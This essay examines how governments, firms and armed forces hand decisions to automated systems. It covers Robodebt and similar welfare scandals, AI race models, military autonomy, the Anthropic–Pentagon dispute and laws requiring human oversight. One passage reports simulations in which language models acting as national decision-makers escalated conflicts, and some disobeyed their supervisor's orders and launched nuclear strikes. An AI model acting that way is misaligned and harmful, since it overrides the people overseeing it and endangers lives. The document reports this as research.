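The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) why the power to make exceptions matters. Teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers have more cases than they can handle and rules that never quite fit, so they have to decide whom to help first, which missing form to overlook and when to insist on the rules. For the citizen, those choices are largely the policy. Lipsky didn't think they were always kind, because overworked officials also ration help, rely on stereotypes and favour the easy cases.

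Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers move this discretion from the caseworker to the people who design the system. In Robodebt, whoever chose to average the income made a decision about every student who had worked for half a year, without meeting any of them.

Part of the Robodebt record supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that officials who can refuse orders help keep a state responsive to its citizens. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor began writing to her supervisor with concerns about the debts that averaging would create, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Under the old procedure, she could have phoned the employer and closed the file, but under the new one she could only complain. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, after her warnings that the government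 was "stealing" from vulnerable people were ignored. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff whenever the agency designs a new programme.

Senior officials had more power to resist and mostly didn't use it. One deputy secretary e-mailed her concerns about averaging while colleagues were still developing the scheme, but two years later she misled the Ombudsman about it.

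The argument explains the Dutch case less well. Staff checked files by hand and had to judge whether a parent had acted in good faith, and their reports show they thought this unlikely. They used their discretion against citizens because managers and ministers wanted results against fraud. The 44% error rate in Michigan's partly human cases also suggests that adding an official isn't enough.

Human discretion worked better at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, so they didn't simply show automation bias. Staff could compare each score with the phone call and the family's records. Officials seem to protect citizens when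 they have their own information, enough time to use it and no reward for being suspicious of people. A government can remove any of these conditions even if it keeps all its officials.

### What it took to stop the programs

Courts and tribunals helped only the people who could bring a case. Robodebt claimants had to understand a debt before they could contest it, but the notices didn't explain the calculation. Some won at a tribunal, whose members ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so later claimants couldn't cite them. When the first of the two Federal Court cases began, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider the part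 legal aid had played when it next reviewed legal aid funding. In Michigan, appeals reached judges, but the backlog grew to more than 26,000 cases by April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

Journalists and parliaments needed documents to investigate these systems. The Detroit Free Press used a freedom of information law to find out about MiDAS's faulty data. The Dutch adviser's memo became public three years after managers rejected it, and only because members of parliament repeatedly asked for it. The Australian inquiry obtained over 958,000 documents, including the early legal advice that cast doubt on averaging.

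Elections did more to expose how the programs had happened than to stop them. The Australian government that introduced Robodebt also ended it, under pressure from the courts. Voters removed that government in 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission. In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal, but his party came first again in the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

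It also helped that the programs were crude. Anyone with payslips could check Robodebt's arithmetic, and because the mistake was the same for everyone, lawyers could bring a single case for hundreds of thousands of people. An AI system that weighs each file differently may produce errors with no obvious pattern, and each claimant would then have to bring a separate case. But an auditor can rerun an AI system on the same file with the claimant's nationality changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. This works only if the agency keeps the system and its records, and the auditor has access to them.

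Australia has been slow to act on the lesson of Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed. It describes current assessments where a tribunal can only order a new assessment, which the system then decides again. If so, claimants can appeal, but the person who hears the appeal can't change the result. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt the department to seek outside legal advice. He reviews the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and thinks that they protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper causes.

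### Where automation helped

Michigan also makes some fully automatic decisions that benefit people. The state lets many people with old convictions clear their records, which makes it easier to find work. When people had to apply to a court, only 6.5% of those eligible cleared their records within five years, J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in 2020. In April 2023 the state began clearing eligible convictions by computer, and reached more than a million people at the start. The program follows fixed rules, as Robodebt did, and no official weighs each case. But people who do nothing now benefit, and anyone the program misses can still apply.

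Automation can also reduce access to benefits. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer studied Indiana, which replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online applications in some counties before others. Within a year, enrolment in food assistance fell by about 15% in the counties that had made the change.

The results of accuracy tests partly resemble those on hiring. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used past cases to simulate an algorithm choosing which New York defendants to release before trial. They calculated that it could reduce the defendants' crimes by up to 25% without jailing more people, though judges may care about things the researchers didn't measure.

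The British government has tested AI on its own office work, with mixed results. It reported in 2025 that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 50,000 public comments on water policy by theme in about two hours, after which officials spent 22 hours checking the result. In a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

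### What governments handed over in 2025 and 2026

British ministers have mostly presented AI as a way to save money and staff time, and the tools they have introduced largely help officials prepare decisions. Some US agencies have gone further. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of its regulations, and had already used it on one unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer wanted speed and told staff that the rules needed only to be good enough. Officials would still review the drafts, so the plan mainly changes who writes them. It could also shift some influence to the AI, because the first draft settles many details that a hurried reviewer won't reopen.

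An American health programme is closer to the Dutch case. Since January 2026, contractors in six states have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The government wants to reduce wasteful care, and it pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician has to confirm every refusal. If these clinicians work for the contractors, who earn more when care is refused, an auditor should check how often they overrule the AI.

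In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement, citing corruption as his reason. Diella already helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The appointment was mainly an announcement, as Rama kept the legal responsibility and the government gave few details of how Diella would choose between bids. Rama's reason is the opposite of Lipsky's concern, since an official who can bend a rule for a desperate family can also bend it for a bribe. But software only moves the opportunity for corruption to the people who configure it. In December 2025, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders.

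The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Its cabinet wants AI agents to transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years, and has approved a shared platform on which ministries can build the agents (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Most of what the government has reported so far is preparation. It held a workshop for about 100 officials in August, signed up 17 technology partners in November and plans to train more than 80,000 employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). In Dubai, a separate programme announced in October will first assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 public bodies (The National, 2026, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*).

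The target is unclear. In October the AI minister spoke of agents *delivering* half of federal services, according to *عمر العلماء* (خليل, 2026), which is a stronger promise than transforming half of all processes. A ministry could meet the weaker version by automating appointment reminders while officials went on making every important decision. If agents do start refusing permits or benefits, residents will have fewer ways to challenge those decisions than Australians had, because the UAE is a rentier state with no political parties and a tightly controlled press.

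Emirati officials also give a reason missing from the three older cases: to strengthen the country's "global leadership in future-ready governance" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). Investors and skilled migrants might move to a country whose permit office serves them better, though claimants will not. A government that wants to be first also has to watch what other governments automate.

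## Rivalry between states and the automation of military decisions

An army that decides more slowly than its enemy can lose a war, which is a greater loss than the investors a country may lose by automating its permit offices late. States compete both to build more capable AI and to use it in their armed forces. A state may get ahead in either contest by taking less care, so the pressure to hand decisions to AI could be stronger than it is for the two lenders.

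### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

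In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *es* to it, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and because those wins are now less safe, it loses *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%.

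The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when they need to take risks. If a fully hostile leader knows it is 0.2 ahead, it cannot choose a safety level above 0.2 without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. The danger also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If *µ* were 2, capability would matter more, and two hostile teams that knew nothing would take every precaution.

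The model makes the pessimistic assumption that a fully hostile team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has nothing more to fear from one. Few governments would consider a rival's lead as bad as the death of their own citizens. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Finally, it assumes that the winner takes everything, although some analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

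### Races that states could avoid

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it safe. In the model, a catastrophe is far worse than losing the race.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two states are equally capable, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and a state that races while the other pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. So pausing alongside its rival is better if that harm is more than about 2.3 times the value of winning. But if the rival races, the state should race too, because the rival's AI endangers everyone anyway and pausing only gives up the chance of winning.

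Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Each state wants to do what the other does, so a joint pause is as stable as a joint race. In the lenders' prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each lender did best by automating, whatever the other did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If so, the main obstacle to a pause is each state's doubt that the other will pause too, which inspections and diplomacy can reduce.

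Roussel and colleagues also find less hopeful cases. If governments think a catastrophe would do fairly little damage, both states race. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to catch up and keeps going. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a joint pause is limited now but growing, because governments act on the danger they perceive, and experts and the public increasingly perceive a danger.

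*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a technology race between two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's technology is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

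Their results reverse the earlier finding about information. If a state can hide its progress for a year, it can build a year's lead before its rival responds, so a promise to go slowly is harder to keep. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could respond to what they learned only by taking more risk at the start. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), other later work also found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

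A high level of danger may not be enough to stop a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers racers who remain exposed to the risk they have already created even after they stop. If that risk is severe but no longer growing, stopping wouldn't make them safer, so the danger doesn't restrain them. If this is right, evidence that the next system would be more dangerous than the last should slow governments down more than general warnings about AI would.

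Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced against each other in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how often people played unsafely. In an unplanned analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90%. The effect of falling behind was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Each player risked only their own setback, whereas a war or an AI disaster would hit both sides.

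In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing. They also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

### The flash war

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a short story about an accidental war. Two countries each build an AI system that monitors the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically with full force, and a malfunction in one of them starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, people watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions and misinforms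 them, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

Critch concludes that the shared cause is the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, and that having a person in the chain doesn't remove it. This is true if the person only passes on what the machine reports. But in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more. Like the staff of the Pennsylvania child-protection hotline, he had his own reason to doubt the machine. Critch's second version assumes that nobody in the chain acts as Petrov did.

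Such doubt is harder when decisions must be made quickly. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause in trading let buyers return, and exchanges later cancelled the worst trades, but no one can undo a missile strike.

No country is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker had to take the last step. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind.

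AI might also keep a crisis calmer than frightened people would, but the experiments so far are discouraging. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All of them escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later test of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't prevent this. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, and a simulation can't show what a model would do with real weapons, but the results give a government reason to test a newer model before relying on its advice.

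### What armed forces have handed over

The public record is incomplete, because armed forces keep most details secret and have an interest in emphasizing human control. It suggests that AI mainly *prepares* planning and targeting decisions, while some drones complete an attack without a pilot controlling them.

Militaries want AI for planning because it is fast. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. The American military is building a command network meant to speed up commanders' decisions. According to Fujimoto and Benz, it will also connect to nuclear command and communications. A commander may still choose the plan, but she can't read 10,000 scenarios, so the software selects which ones she sees.

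AI also reduces the staff needed for targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven system could match a targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the military says humans make the final decisions.

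That assurance leaves open how much the final decision changes. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, these 20-second reviews were nominal oversight, shorter than the 72 seconds the loan officer spends reviewing each refusal.

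Drones are the clearest example of an enemy forcing armies to delegate decisions to software. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so developers have added software that can finish an attack after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person usually still picks the target. But jamming doesn't always force delegation, because both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control.

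The other reason militaries automate decisions is that they want to field more machines than people can closely supervise. Someone supervising 50 drones has only about a second per minute for each. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By August 2025, it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports.

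### What American and Chinese policy requires

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that senior officials have reviewed may select and strike targets without further human action, and the human judgment may consist of deciding when and where to switch it on.

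China has called for limits on autonomous weapons, but it defines unacceptable ones narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the United Nations weapons talks lists the features of an "unacceptable" system, including acting without human control throughout its task and being impossible to stop. A weapon that people could switch off would apparently not meet this definition. Both countries can therefore truthfully promise human control while giving AI many military decisions.

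In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened American policy on buying AI by instructing that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". This led to an open conflict with Anthropic, whose contracts ruled out two uses.

### The Pentagon and a supplier that wanted limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model or enforce the limits technically. The Pentagon had nevertheless cleared the company for classified work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

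That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. The company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

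The government's case rested on who should decide how the military could use Claude. An official warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The official also claimed that the company wanted an approval role, because its leaders had said in one meeting that the military would have to call them for an exception to the limits. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The Pentagon also denied wanting the forbidden uses. WFMD reports that its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons "that operate without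 human involvement".

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. She found that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. She also noted that the day after the formal designation, a senior official had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as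 that kind of risk.

Both rulings stood in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has overturned similar panels in three major cases since 2018.

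Even if Anthropic won its case completely, its limits wouldn't be restored. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a memo to his staff. A supplier that asks for limits can therefore lose the contract to a rival that asks for fewer, much as Lender A loses borrowers to Lender B. The blacklisting also threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor, so refusal could lose it more than the Pentagon contract.

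### Whether commanders would give up control

Armed forces have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Commanders want weapons that do what they expect, and an army whose weapons hit its own side may lose the war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. An official review found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that poorly controlled systems are bad business, and Amodei also argued against autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability.

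The argument gives armies a reason for restraint only where autonomy performs worse than the alternative. When jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, software that misses a quarter of the time is still an improvement. Armies also notice some errors more than others. An army whose drone misses a tank loses the drone and perhaps a position, but if the drone hits a family, the family suffers far more than the army does. As with the lender's wrong refusals, an army that considers only its own losses will tolerate too many such mistakes.

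The desire for control can also lead commanders to favour automation. A general may prefer software to soldiers who hesitate or refuse orders, just as a dictator may want police who never refuse them.

### Why a state might want its enemy to keep people in command

The flash war gives countries a further reason for restraint, because each is in danger from the other's mistakes. Suppose that each country's warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every 20 years, and that officers with the time and information to doubt it catch nine in ten. If both countries automate retaliation, a false alarm starts a war about once in ten years. If only country A keeps its officers, such a war starts about once in 18 years, and over 90% of the remaining danger comes from country B's system. If both keep their officers, it starts about once in a century. Country A is safer if it keeps its own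 officers, but once it has done so, it gains far more if B keeps its officers too.

This gives rivals something to trade even if they distrust each other. A might reasonably share with B methods for checking false alarms, or avoid deploying weapons that would leave B's officers only a few minutes to decide. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of losing its deterrent could make a state quick to use its weapons even if the fear was unfounded, so A would also gain by making B feel less vulnerable.

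The same reasoning is much weaker for ordinary combat. A would like B's drones to wait for a human pilot because waiting makes them easier to defeat, and B knows this. When A urges human control of battlefield weapons, B may see only an attempt to slow it down. The two sides' shared interest in human control is strongest where a mistake would destroy them both. Jamming, the speed of combat and the number of weapons involved create the most pressure for autonomy in smaller engagements, where a mistake would not have that result.

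## Laws that require a human decision, and taxes on automation

A government can order every lender in the country to keep its loan officers, whereas an army can't order its enemy to keep people in command. If Lender A and Lender B both have to obey, neither loses borrowers to the other by keeping its officers, and their dilemma disappears. Many laws require some human role, but most would still let Lender B automate nearly every decision.

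| What the law demands | Example | What Lender B would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A person somewhere in the process | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Have someone who can watch the system and stop it |
| A person who decides | California's law on health insurers' refusals | Have a qualified person make each refusal |
| A person who hears appeals | Safeguards in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Answer the applicants who complain |
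| Payment for harm | Discrimination law | Nothing in advance, but pay if it loses in court |

Liability leaves a firm free to automate, but it can make human checks worth paying for. If Lender B had to pay an applicant $9,000 for each wrong refusal, on top of the $1,000 it already loses, it would keep checking refusals until the AI made fewer than one such mistake in 5,000 files, instead of one in 500. This works only if applicants find out they were wrongly refused and sue. Courts seem willing to hold firms responsible when people sue. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

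### When a decision counts as automated in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a firm may still automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it.

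A firm that relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision must at least let the person put her case to a human and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Lender B could therefore ask for consent on the application form, automate every decision and employ a few people to handle complaints, if regulators accepted the consent as freely given. In Michigan, many people wrongly accused of benefit fraud never appealed, so a right to contest decisions may protect few of the people it is meant for.

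Firms can also try to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automation by having an employee approve each result after a glance, but courts have limited this. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. Bank staff formally made the lending decisions, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the court treated the score as the decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

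Regulators similarly expect a reviewer to have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data, according to the World Economic Forum article. These judges and regulators asked whether people had influence over the decision beyond their formal authority. But the Uber drivers went to court in 2020 and waited more than two years for that judgment, and most people who lose an account or a loan don't sue.

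In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Negotiations over the final law come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing prohibition stands until those negotiations finish.

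Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already loosened its version. A 2025 law lets firms automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human review on request, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The law defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how much the decision relies on profiling.

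### What the AI Act will require, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on benefits. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not stop them from relying too much on the system.

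The article does not require a person to look at every application. One supervisor who understood Lender B's system and could stop it might satisfy the law while the system decided thousands of cases. Such a supervisor could still prevent some disasters like Knight Capital's, where nobody understood what the system was doing. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on a match, two competent people must each confirm it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

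These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as lending and hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the regulation moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs.

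The amendment also relaxed employers' duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers now only have to take measures to support it. The amendment clarified a grace period for existing systems as well. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A supplier might therefore rush a system to market in November 2027, but AI products change so often that many would soon lose the exemption.

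### American rules on medical refusals, hiring and firing

Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI to help with the decision, but not to make it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws restricting AI in insurers' decisions later in 2025.

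An earlier case shows how easily companies can follow such a rule in name only. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Many states already expected a doctor to examine such claims. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests and that ProPublica had misrepresented it. A state can now ask an insurer how long its doctors spend on each file, but patients can see only that a doctor signed the refusal.

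The state laws also have a large gap. About two thirds of Americans with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules. If an employer switches to such a plan, California's requirement no longer applies.

Workers have gained less from these laws than patients have. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. He said its restrictions were too broad and would burden firms using harmless tools. He had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. California instead relies mostly on liability, and regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that its discrimination law covers automated hiring.

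Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission and publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law.

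### Whether people can do the job the law gives them

Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. He argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence shows they mostly can't. People follow its bad advice and overrule its good advice, and he expects better training and design to fix only part of the problem. Experiments with people checking algorithms' output partly support him, though law students reviewing court files caught most of the AI's errors.

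Green's other objection is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable program decide alone may adopt it once the rules promise human review. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a secret risk score when sentencing, partly because the judges kept the final say. If such a program harms someone, the blame falls on the front-line official who failed to stop it rather than on the agency or its supplier. Reviewers fail partly because they are often "on a tight schedule", according to Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

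He proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get the public's approval for the plan.

Several legal scholars and philosophers accept much of this criticism but would keep the human role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that, besides correcting errors, people can take responsibility, treat an applicant with respect or deliberately slow the process down. A law should therefore specify what the person is for, because someone who is good at explaining a refusal may be bad at detecting a faulty one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information, control over her own attention and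 a real intention to do the job. A loan officer who has 72 seconds per file and cannot see the payslips lacks the information she needs, even though she has the power to change the outcome.

Institutional review can fail too, as it did when a senior official misled the Ombudsman's office about Robodebt. Green would require the evidence before the program starts, when officials have less to hide, but they might still exaggerate it. His argument is strongest against laws that only require a reviewer. A law would answer much of his objection if it made agencies plant errors and publish how many their reviewers caught.

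### Two pilots in the cockpit

The human roles that have survived best are easy for anyone to see. European and American rules require at least two pilots on large passenger planes, although software does most of the flying on a typical flight. The rules therefore protect pilots' role in decisions more than their share of the work.

Airlines have had a strong financial reason to challenge the requirement for two pilots in the cockpit. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless planes could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Airbus and Cathay Pacific worked on a more modest change that would let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so long flights could carry fewer relief pilots.

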